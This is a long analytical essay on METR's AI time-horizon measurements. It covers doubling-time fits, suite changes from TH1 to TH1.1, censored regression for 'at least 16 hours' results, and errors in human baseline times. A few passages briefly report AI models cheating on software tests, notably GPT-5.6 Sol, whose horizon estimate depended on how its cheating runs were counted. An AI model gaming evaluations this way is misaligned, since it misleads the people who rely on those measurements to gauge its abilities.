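The four shapes tie partly because the deviation term lets each AI model's ability lie above or below the trend, so a poorly shaped trend can fit almost as well as a better one if the deviations compensate. When the score leaves out individual results, as is usual, the AI model's results on other tasks determine its ability almost completely, so the trend hardly affects the prediction. Leaving out whole AI models, especially the newest ones, would be a harder test of the four shapes and closer to what a forecaster needs.

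The exponent in Moss's power law could have shown growth slower than exponential, but the estimate pointed to faster growth. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from the prior assumption, so the horizons contain almost no information about it.

Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the 2025 paper, replied that METR has data back to 2019 and that some of the shapes seemed unlikely to fit the earlier trend. He guessed that a linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Early data could matter for the quadratic, for example, because a quadratic that curves upwards has a lowest point, before which older models would have longer horizons than newer ones. This may not show in data from 2023 onwards, but a strongly curved quadratic would be absurd if extended back to GPT-2.

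Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined TH1 and TH1.1 data. Adding the early models did not distinguish between the shapes. The scores now differed by at most about three points, and the Brier scores were near 0.064. This is probably because the quadratic and power law can bend less when they also have to fit the early years, so they are closer to the straight line. However, Moss saw a kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that none of the smooth trends fit well. He thought the TH1.1 data alone were probably better for forecasting, because they begin at about the kink.

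Moss had not fitted a trend with a bend because the computations took too long. Korenblit, a data science student who replied to the post, fitted one, using a version of the model that also allows for errors in the human times. The best-fitting bend was again in early 2024. Weighting the two fits by predictive performance gave the bent trend 64% and the straight one 36%, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

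Estimates of the bend's size vary much more than estimates of its date. Korenblit's slope after the bend is nearly eight times the slope before it. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes a change from threefold to tenfold growth a year, which only doubles the slope, and Epoch AI's two lines differ by a factor of two to three. A very flat first segment would produce a ratio as large as Korenblit's, and TH1.1 has such a segment because the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon (3.5 and 3.6 minutes).

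### Has growth already begun to level off?

All the estimates so far assume that growth continues. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a sigmoid is also plausible. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and then levels off. They fitted one to the TH1 horizons of 15 frontier models. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes per day peaks, was 6 June 2025, five months before the newest model in their data.

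METR had rejected S-curves because the horizon showed no sign of slowing. An early S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change its fitted ceiling. Ge and colleagues reached a different result largely because they minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR uses logarithms. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models dominate the fit. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 300 to the sum of squares, ten times as much as predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4. Their sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they warn that the two fits optimise different things. A sigmoid that closely follows the last few horizons in minutes is weak evidence of whether the growth rate fell in percentage terms.

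They also offered a reason to expect a slowdown. In their model, overall capability is the product of base capability, which comes mostly from larger models and more data, and a reasoning component that arrived with o1-preview. Each follows its own sigmoid, with fitted inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. So growth can look exponential as long as new components replace those that have levelled off, and it ends when no new ones arrive.

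Their theorem makes a simplified version of this precise, with k components whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Before the first inflection point, f grows about as fast as e^(kx). The growth rate then falls by roughly one each time a component levels off, until f stops growing. Because its growth rate can only fall, this simplified version could explain a slowdown but not the acceleration of 2024. The fitted version can produce that acceleration because it switches the reasoning component on only for reasoning models.

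Later horizons contradict the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the measured horizons around June 2025 were 94 minutes (o3, in April) and 109 minutes (Grok 4, in July), so the fit implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. In December 2025, two months before the preprint, METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker with a TH1 horizon of 289 minutes. The interval for that measurement reached down to 110 minutes, so it was not decisive, but the 9 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 are far above that ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among forecasts that predicted a trend would level off too soon, before repeated underestimates of solar power.

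Ge and colleagues presented their curve as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast, and called continued exponential growth plausible. Its failure rules out an inflection point in mid-2025. But a sigmoid with an inflection point several years ahead would look almost the same as an exponential on every horizon measured so far.

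## How much do the results depend on which tasks are used?

When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1 in January 2026, it remeasured 14 AI models on the new set of tasks, which shows how much the trend depends on the suite. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the original paper, removed 15 tasks and changed 53. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. METR mostly removed or changed tasks that had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or that an AI model could easily pass by cheating. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are unchanged from TH1.

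The doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 to 131 days. METR's horizons for individual AI models explain why:

| AI model | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
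| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' horizons rose, so the line became steeper. METR's two trend lines since 2023 are fitted to slightly different sets of models, but this explains very little of the difference between them. A line through the six frontier models in the table (all except Claude Opus 4) has a doubling time of 172 days with the TH1 horizons and 137 days with the TH1.1 horizons, almost the same gap as between METR's two lines.

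Most of that gap comes from GPT-4. Replacing only its two horizons shortens the doubling time from 172 to 145 days, while replacing only the four 2025 horizons shortens it to 161. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* called the faster growth the most relevant news in the update. However, no AI model had improved between the two measurements, and the biggest reason for the faster growth was that two models from 2023 had shorter horizons in the update.

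METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If the new tasks were all harder for AI than their lengths suggested by the same factor, every horizon would fall by about the same factor and the slope would stay the same. The slope changes if the factor depends on length. New short tasks that are unusually hard for AI lower the horizons of weak models, and new long tasks that are unusually easy raise the horizons of strong ones, which matches the pattern in the table.

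The size of the change also supports METR's explanation. On TH1, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, so the new estimate of 131 days is only just inside it. As METR points out, that interval describes the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites overlap heavily. If METR had drawn the new tasks at random from the same distribution, the doubling time should have changed less. The change of evaluation software probably played only a small part, and it can't explain the 35% fall for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which METR ran on the old software both times.

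METR attributes the shift to updating its pool of tasks without a rigid selection rule. It considers the new suite better overall, enough to justify slightly changing the quantity it estimates. The doubling times of 165 and 131 days therefore describe two slightly different mixtures of software tasks. More runs or more AI models would make each figure more precise, but they couldn't show which mixture is right.

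### Why task errors partly cancel

METR says in its note on modelling assumptions that the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty in its results, and that it often makes a single horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The slope of the trend is less uncertain because much of this error affects different AI models in the same way. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between AI models in which tasks they could complete.

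To see how much this helps, suppose the errors in two AI models' log horizons have the same standard deviation s and a correlation ρ. The growth from one model to the other is the difference between the two log horizons, and its error has a standard deviation of

s × √(2(1 − ρ))

A 95% interval of a factor of two either way corresponds to an s of about half a doubling. The error in the growth would then be 0.71 doublings if the errors were independent (ρ = 0), and 0.37 doublings if ρ were 0.73. The 0.73 describes which tasks the models solve, not the errors in their horizons, so it is only a rough guide to ρ.

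The effect on the slope also depends on how many doublings separate the two models. GPT-2 and o3 are nearly 12 doublings apart. Their errors are probably almost independent, because one-step tasks determine GPT-2's horizon and tasks of an hour or more largely determine o3's, but an error of 0.71 doublings is only 6% of the growth between them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 share many more informative tasks but are only 2.4 doublings apart, so an error of 0.37 doublings is 15% of the growth between them. The long-run slope is therefore robust to the choice of tasks mainly because the horizons span a wide range, while a slope for recent years is robust only if the errors are correlated.

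That correlation is weakest for tasks that only the newest AI models can do. If GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 all fail a ten-hour task on every run, removing it hardly changes their curves, which already predicted failure. If the newest model succeeds on the task, removing the task lowers only that model's horizon. The newest model is also at the end of the trend line, where it has high leverage.

### Leaving out parts of the suite

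Developers could in principle train on publicly available tasks, so METR recalculated models' horizons without them. These tasks make up about 15% of TH1.1 and include one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five remaining RE-Bench tasks. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some upwards and some downwards, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

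The five RE-Bench tasks caused almost all of this drop. Claude Opus 4.5 already succeeded every time on one of them. On the other four, success rates rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and in simple checks METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. These are optimisation tasks, which Claude Opus 4.6 is generally very good at. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

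The effect on the doubling time depends on the period. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 to the five AI models used earlier to illustrate leverage (GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) gives a doubling time of 144 days with Opus 4.6's full horizon and 151 days with its private-only horizon. Without GPT-4, the remaining models were all released within a year of each other, and the doubling time is 109 days with the full horizon and 131 with the private-only one. Including or excluding five research-engineering tasks can therefore change the recent growth rate as much as the move from TH1 to TH1.1 did.

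Other changes to the suite make less difference. METR found that removing the one-step SWAA tasks changes horizons by less than 10%, and so does dropping the weighting that stops large task families from dominating. This applies to AI models from GPT-4 onwards, since the horizons of older models depend on SWAA.

The SWAA tasks also make the link between task length and difficulty look tighter. Kwa and colleagues found that length explained 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. A commenter on the forum post *How to game the METR plot* repeated the calculation without SWAA and got 51%. The slope barely changed, with the success rate falling by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length instead of 7.2. A METR researcher replied that the percentage falls when tasks cover a narrower range of lengths. If every task took 47 minutes, length could explain none of the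 variation. The similar slopes support this reply. But 51% also means that human time doesn't explain about half of the variation in difficulty for AI among the tasks that now matter most, which is why the results depend so much on which tasks are sampled.

Kwa and colleagues also split the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks by how messy they were. They scored each task against 16 factors that separate tidy test problems from real work, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the solver works. AI models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, and their performance on the messier tasks showed no sign of a plateau.

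This test covers a limited range of messiness, because even the messiest tasks in the suite have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's November 2026 evaluations went beyond this range. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. A task that every model fails gives no information about the growth rate, so it is unknown whether the similar trends would extend to such work.

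### Only 14 tasks between one and four hours

The best-known complaint about the suite is that it has too few tasks near the frontier. Shashwat Goel pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that frontier models' horizons moved through the range of one to four hours in 2025, where TH1 had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. There were six of those, mostly capture-the-flag contests, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. Goel suspected that Anthropic had limited training in hacking skills for safety reasons, in which case the horizon partly reflected a company policy.

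Goel also argued that a developer could raise its model's horizon, deliberately or not, by training on similar tasks, since HCAST's documentation lists the tasks' topics. He thought solving one or two more of the 14 tasks would significantly increase the horizon.

We can approximate the size of this effect by assuming that tasks are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale and that an AI model solves nearly all tasks below some length and almost none above it. The number of tasks it solves then determines its horizon. The 14 tasks between one and four hours span two doublings, so there are seven per doubling. Solving one more task lengthens the horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, and solving two more lengthens it by 22%. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty METR already reports for such horizons, such as GPT-5's interval of 68 to 281 minutes on TH1. In the five-model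 example, a 22% longer horizon for GPT-5 would shorten the doubling time by only about two days.

Training that improves a whole category of tasks is a more serious problem. Most of the tasks in this range were cybersecurity or machine-learning problems, and Goel noted that OpenAI had openly targeted these skills. If developers began doing this in 2025, recent models' horizons would rise relative to what the same models can do on other work, while older models' horizons would stay the same, so the errors would not cancel. The private-only test doesn't rule this out, because a developer can train on a topic without seeing the tasks.

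METR staff replied in the comments under the post, and one of them showed that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve. A co-author of the original paper disagreed with some of Goel's claims but agreed that the limited number and distribution of tasks is one of the main reasons people overrate or misread time horizons.

Others commented that the estimate didn't depend on 14 tasks alone. The success curve uses every task in the suite, so results on 30-minute and eight-hour tasks also help determine where it crosses 50%. One commenter instead estimated horizons only from tasks of similar length, without assuming a particular curve. The intervals were somewhat wider, but the trend was similar. This is good evidence for the long-run trend but weaker evidence about recent growth. Another commenter thought it was absurd to estimate recent growth from so few tasks.

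The complaint became garbled as it spread. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* said that METR's test "only covers 14 samples", although the suite had 170 tasks at the time.

### The top of the suite

By 2026 frontier models' horizons had passed four hours, a range where most tasks lack a measured human time and the longest tasks are scarce. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none over 30 hours. The long tasks added in TH1.1 did help for a while, reducing the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times its horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1.

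Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few failures to put a useful upper bound on its horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave the interval as 5 to 66 hours in April 2026. No task is close to 66 hours long, so the upper end comes entirely from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. Lee also reported that METR staff urged people not to rely too heavily on the result, and that one of them, David Rein, stressed how noisy the measurement is.

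For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95% interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and quotes METR's description of the result as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". The interval extends from about half of 16 hours to more than three times 16 hours. The suite has plenty of tasks near the lower end but none near the upper end.

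Little evidence separates a 16-hour horizon from a 55-hour one. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a flat success curve, with a β of about 0.6. If Claude Mythos Preview's curve is equally flat, the odds formula (h/t)^β gives it a 45% chance of success on a 22-hour task if its horizon is 16 hours and 63% if it is 55 hours. That is an average of 2.3 successes against 3.2 over the five longest tasks. The 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours help a little more, with about 14 successes expected against 19. But chance alone often changes such a count by two or three, and by more if several tasks belong to the same family.

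METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next AI model it ran on the suite, ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. The suite could not measure a horizon of 270 hours even without cheating, because that is nine times the length of its longest task.

The 80% horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR removed the public tasks, 80% horizons generally changed more than 50% horizons did, and the 80% horizons of many recent models fell. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the alarm about the ceiling is misplaced because the suite is exhausted only at the 50% level and has plenty of headroom at 80% or 95% success. He is right that an 80% horizon of an hour or two has many tasks on both sides of it, but that horizon comes from the same fitted curve, whose upper part the suite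 no longer constrains.

### How a trend line should treat "at least 16 hours"

If an AI model passes most of the longest tasks, its results look much the same whether its true horizon is 30 hours or 300. The measurement then gives only a lower bound, which statisticians call a censored value. Similarly, when a medical study ends with some patients still alive, researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long.

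When an AI model's horizon is known only to be "at least 16 hours", leaving the model out makes growth look slower than it is, because the missing points are always the highest ones. Entering the horizon as exactly 16 hours also underestimates growth if the true value is higher, and the problem gets worse over time. If the next four frontier models all had results of "at least 16 hours" and a forecaster plotted each at 16, the trend would appear to have stopped.

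A censored regression uses the bound for what it is. For an ordinary point, the fit considers how probable the measured horizon is, given the line. For a censored point, it uses the probability that the horizon exceeds the bound c:

P = 1 − Φ((log c − a − b × d)/s)

Here a + b × d is the line's value at the model's release date, s is now the scatter around the line, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a normally distributed variable falls below a given value. The point pulls the line upwards if the line is below the bound, but has almost no effect if the line is well above it, because P is then close to 1.

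The next table adds Claude Mythos Preview, dated to April 2026, to the earlier example of six AI models. The last column leaves out GPT-4, so it covers only models from 2025 and 2026.

| Treatment of Claude Mythos Preview | Doubling time with GPT-4 | Doubling time without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 144 days | 109 days |
| Exactly 16 hours | 140 days | 109 days |
| At least 16 hours | 138 days | 105 days |
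| At least 8.5 hours | 143 days | 109 days |
| Exactly 55 hours | 127 days | 84 days |

Entering the new point as "at least 16 hours" gives a slightly shorter doubling time than the two shortcuts do. However, METR's interval goes down to 8.5 hours, so 16 hours is not a hard minimum. With the more cautious bound of 8.5 hours, the new point barely affects the fit, because both lines already predict a longer horizon than that for April 2026. Entering the upper end of the interval as if METR had measured it shortens the recent doubling time by almost a quarter. A forecaster who takes the top of such an interval as evidence of faster growth is relying on the part of the curve where METR has no tasks.

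Ideally, the fit would use the full uncertainty for every AI model, including how the errors are correlated. METR's line weights all models equally, which mattered little in 2025, but the newest horizons are now much less certain than the older ones.

Censored regression can stop a bound from distorting the line, but it can't measure the growth rate beyond 16 hours. That requires longer tasks, which METR added in its November 2026 update. If METR joins the old and new horizons into one trend, it will face the same problem as in January, because a different mixture of tasks can change the slope as well as the level. METR can check for this by measuring the same AI models on both suites.

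## How accurate are the human completion times?

Longer tasks improve the measurement only if METR knows how long they take humans. Every success curve plots success against human completion time, so an error in a task's time puts its passes and failures at the wrong point on the horizontal axis.

The effect on the trend depends on whether the error is the same for short and long tasks. Suppose that

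recorded length = k × (true length)^γ

The factor k applies to every task equally. If k is 2, METR has recorded every task at twice its true length. The exponent γ describes an error that changes with length. If γ is above 1, METR has exaggerated long tasks more than short ones. A success curve fitted to the recorded lengths then gives

recorded horizon = k × (true horizon)^γ

and the fitted doubling time is T/γ, where T is the true one. The factor k drops out, so only errors that change with length affect the slope.

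Errors in the slope affect forecasts much more than errors in the level of the horizons. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a one-month horizon eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

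In a METR note, one of the paper's main authors argues that even errors that grow with task length hardly affect the doubling time, because the tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000. This is true of the long-run trend. If METR had overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks twofold relative to the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between, γ would be 1.08 and the true doubling time would be 224 days instead of 207.

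The same error matters much more over a short range. The horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 113 days. If METR had overestimated five-hour tasks twofold relative to one-hour tasks, the true doubling time would be 193 days, close to the long-run trend. Most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, a weakness the note credits the author's colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out.

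### Measured and estimated lengths

In the 2025 paper, 148 tasks had timed human attempts and 21 had only researchers' estimates. The researchers based these estimates on similar tasks with measured times and on quality-assurance runs, in which someone attempts a task without following the strict timing rules.

Estimated completion times are concentrated among the longest tasks. In TH1, six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times. In TH1.1, according to METR, only five of 31 do. The share with measured times fell from 43% to 16% just as frontier models reached these lengths.

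Even the five measured times may not be completion times. TH1.1 contains five RE-Bench tasks, and their eight hours is the time limit people worked under, not the time they needed to reach a target. If these are the five measured tasks, METR has no measured completion time for any task of eight hours or more. RE-Bench participants could also use AI tools, so the passing score may be higher than people could reach unaided, which would make AI models' horizons look shorter.

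In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry estimated the size of the errors in human completion times. For measured times, Barry took tasks that several people had completed and compared each person's time with the task's geometric mean. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the true length. For estimated times, Barry used tasks whose length a researcher had estimated before anyone completed them. About 80% of these estimates were within a factor of four.

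Averaging several people's times reduces the error in a task's measured length. In Barry's model, the logarithm of the recorded length has a standard error of 0.78/√n if n people completed the task, and 1.05 if a researcher estimated the length instead. When three people completed the task, the recorded length should be within a factor of 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. The longest tasks mostly have a single estimate, so they have the largest errors.

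### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded

Even if errors are equally likely to go up or down, the tasks with the longest recorded times will mostly be overestimates. Suppose a suite has 30 four-hour tasks and six 12-hour tasks, and each recorded time is equally likely to be a third of the true length, correct, or three times the true length. On average, ten of the four-hour tasks and two of the 12-hour tasks will be recorded as 12 hours, and two more 12-hour tasks will be recorded as 36 hours. Of the 14 tasks recorded as 12 hours or more, ten really take four hours.

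An AI model that passes those ten tasks gets credit for 12-hour work. The errors also flatten its success curve, because some easy tasks are recorded as long and some hard tasks as short. A flatter curve still crosses 50% at about the same task length if the model's horizon is in the middle of the suite's range. If the horizon is near the top, nearly all the data lie on one side, and the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon gets shorter instead, because the model fails some hard tasks with short recorded lengths. Barry roughly estimates that 80% horizons should be about 20% longer, but anything from no change to 50% longer is possible.

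### Two corrections

Barry first capped task lengths, recording every task above eight hours as exactly eight hours. This reduced recent AI models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15% and affected older models less. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which Barry takes as a sign that a few wildly overestimated tasks don't explain the long horizons. The cap doesn't correct errors in recorded lengths under eight hours, though, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

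Capping also has little effect on the slope. In the six-model example from the previous section, cutting every horizon except GPT-4's by 15% lengthens the doubling time from 144 to 149 days. Without GPT-4, the doubling time stays at 109 days, because all the remaining horizons are cut by the same percentage.

The second correction, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), works by making the data worse. Barry added random noise to the task lengths, refitted the horizon, and repeated this 200 times at each of several noise levels. The relationship between the noise and the horizon then shows what the horizon would be with no noise at all. Barry fitted

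horizon with added noise / original horizon = e^(cλ)

where λ is the variance of the added noise as a multiple of the variance already in the data. Setting λ to −1 removes the original noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, adding as much noise again (λ = 1) lengthened the horizon by an average of about 57%, so removing the noise should divide it by 1.57. That is a cut of 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes.

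The calculation extrapolates from noisier data to cleaner data that nobody has, and the individual simulations varied a lot. With λ = 1, the middle 95% of them ranged from no change to a horizon 150% longer, so Barry can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. The correction also depends on the success curve, ranging from 6% when all AI models share the same slope to 39% with another shape. The corrected horizons varied less, from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes, and all lie inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours that Lee reported.

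The noise made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so it is reasonable to look at the effect of correcting only the newest point. In the six-model example, cutting Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% lengthens the doubling time from 144 to 150 days, or from 109 to 128 days without GPT-4. On a trend line going back to 2019, the cut changes the doubling time by only two or three days. A 60% cut would reduce the horizon to 4 hours 48 minutes, shorter than Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon, so Claude Opus 4.6 would no longer count as a frontier model.

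SIMEX assumes that the errors of different tasks are independent. If researchers consistently overestimate or underestimate long tasks, it can't detect this.

### Who the people were

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times are too flawed for the trend to mean anything. METR recruited the people it timed (its "baseliners") mainly through its employees' professional networks. HCAST had 140 baseliners, and Witkin estimates that each task in the 2025 paper had about three successful attempts, with the same people completing several tasks. He argues that results from such a small, unrepresentative group can't be generalized to software engineers as a whole.

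Witkin also objects to how the baseliners were paid. They received $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest on a task. Only one person could win the speed bonus, so he thinks most people would have earned more by working slowly. Kwa and colleagues say people could earn more by guessing quickly, or by giving up on a hard task and moving on to another. If other tasks were available, that would also weaken the incentive to work slowly, because an extra hour on one task would replace a paid hour on the next.

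METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication, but its researchers have addressed most of these points elsewhere. In the METR note, one of them agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners had less context than ordinary employees, which lengthens the recorded times, but were more skilled than the average engineer, which shortens them. According to the note, different conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, using the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean would lengthen task times by about 25%. If such a change alters all task times by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same.

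Witkin is right that METR's published interval leaves out uncertainty in the human times, but Kwa and colleagues tested that uncertainty separately. They multiplied every task's length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baseline times, repeated this 10,000 times, and found little effect on the projected date of a one-month horizon. The results were also largely the same when they used only the fastest or only the slowest time for each task that at least two people had completed. ErnestScribbler's separate check, described earlier, is consistent with these findings.

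These tests are good evidence that the doubling time doesn't depend on which baseliner METR happened to hire for a given task. They are weaker evidence about recent growth, because the paper's tests used AI models whose horizons were well below the longest tasks, and because an error shared by all the long tasks would not cancel out the way independent random errors mostly do.

### What happens to failed attempts

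A task's length depends only on the times of the people who completed it. Suppose six people try a task. Three finish in two, three and four hours, and the others give up after four. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours, but half the group hadn't finished after four hours, so a typical time for the whole group is at least four hours.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes recorded lengths too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeeded. In that case γ is below 1 and AI models are improving faster than the trend line indicates. Survival analysis would correct for this by counting a failed four-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than four hours. The researchers rejected it because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom, an interruption or the wrong expertise.

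The choice matters a great deal if the goal is to compare AI models with people. Kwa and colleagues fitted a success curve to the baseliners' own attempts and got a human horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. They think 1.5 hours is too low because of the pay scheme. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead looks for the task length at which an AI model's success rate equals that of the baseliners. With h and β for the AI model (A) and the people (H), the two curves cross at a length t where

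log t = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

If the two curves are almost equally steep, the denominator is close to zero, so a small change in the human data moves the crossing point enormously. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates that if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

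### Contractors and maintainers

A person's familiarity with a project can matter more than their skill. Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers of one of METR's own software projects with outside contractors on five of the project's issues. Maintainers then scored each solution as they would an ordinary pull request (a proposed change to the code), giving it 1 if they could accept it unchanged and 0.25 if it needed small corrections first.

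| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error caused by a missing folder | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| Part of a two-part issue (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Comments in ten Python files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 0.75 |
| Missing weights in the bootstrap | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.6 | 0.25 |

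Witkin takes these ratios as proof that METR's task lengths are inflated. METR also says on its tracker page that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. But the ratios don't apply directly to METR's suite, because METR designed its tasks to need little background knowledge, whereas these issues came from real work on a project the contractors had never seen.

The AI models' results also fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never completed the issue about comments in 30 runs, although it took a maintainer five minutes. Their success rates were roughly those predicted from the contractors' times. Contractors often didn't know the tools the project used, while the AI models knew the tools but struggled with the larger codebase. This supports reading a horizon as a newcomer's time, but there are too few issues to establish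 an exact conversion to an experienced employee's time.

A ratio that changes with task length would bias the estimated doubling time. Witkin expects specialists to save the most time on long tasks, in which case METR's scale would be too stretched at the top and the true doubling time would be longer. The few available comparisons suggest the opposite. Kwa and colleagues also timed baseliners on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with estimated times for an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code. Four tasks in the under-15-minute category, which the researchers had counted as 3.9 minutes each, took a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. Two in the one-to-four-hour category, counted as 120 minutes each, took an average of 132 minutes.

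Newcomers seem to spend a roughly fixed amount of time getting started, which is a large part of a short task and a small part of a long one. If so, measuring tasks by how long they take experienced engineers would give shorter doubling times. But none of the comparisons includes a task of eight hours or more, so Witkin could still be right about the longest tasks.

Tasks in METR's suite include the same fixed overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead had doubled the recorded length of tasks near GPT-4's horizon, that horizon would be 1.75 minutes instead of 3.5, and the doubling time in the six-model example would be 126 days instead of 144.

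## Does the curve fitted to each AI model's results matter?

Even with perfect data on how long tasks take humans, METR would have to choose a shape for each AI model's success curve. For the newest models, few tasks are near the length at which the curve crosses 50%, so the horizon depends heavily on how the curve fits the many shorter tasks.

### Surprising failures on easy tasks

Logistic regression fits the curve with the lowest total penalty, where each result adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. If the curve predicts a 50% chance of success and the AI model fails, the penalty is 0.7. If it predicts 99.9% and the AI model fails, the penalty is 6.9, about as much as ten failures at 50%.

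The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. Suppose an AI model succeeds in 90% of runs on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%. The average log loss per run is then 0.69, the same as if the curve had predicted 50% for every run. The fit reduces this loss by lowering β, which flattens the whole curve.

A flatter curve has a shorter 80% horizon because it starts to fall earlier. For a strong AI model, it also has a longer 50% horizon. A logistic fit always predicts the same weighted total of successes as the AI model achieved. If the curve predicts fewer successes on easy tasks, it must predict more on hard ones, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so there are no failures that could lower the curve at those lengths.

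In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry showed this with Claude Opus 4.6. He changed the data so that the AI model succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change had only improved the model's results, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

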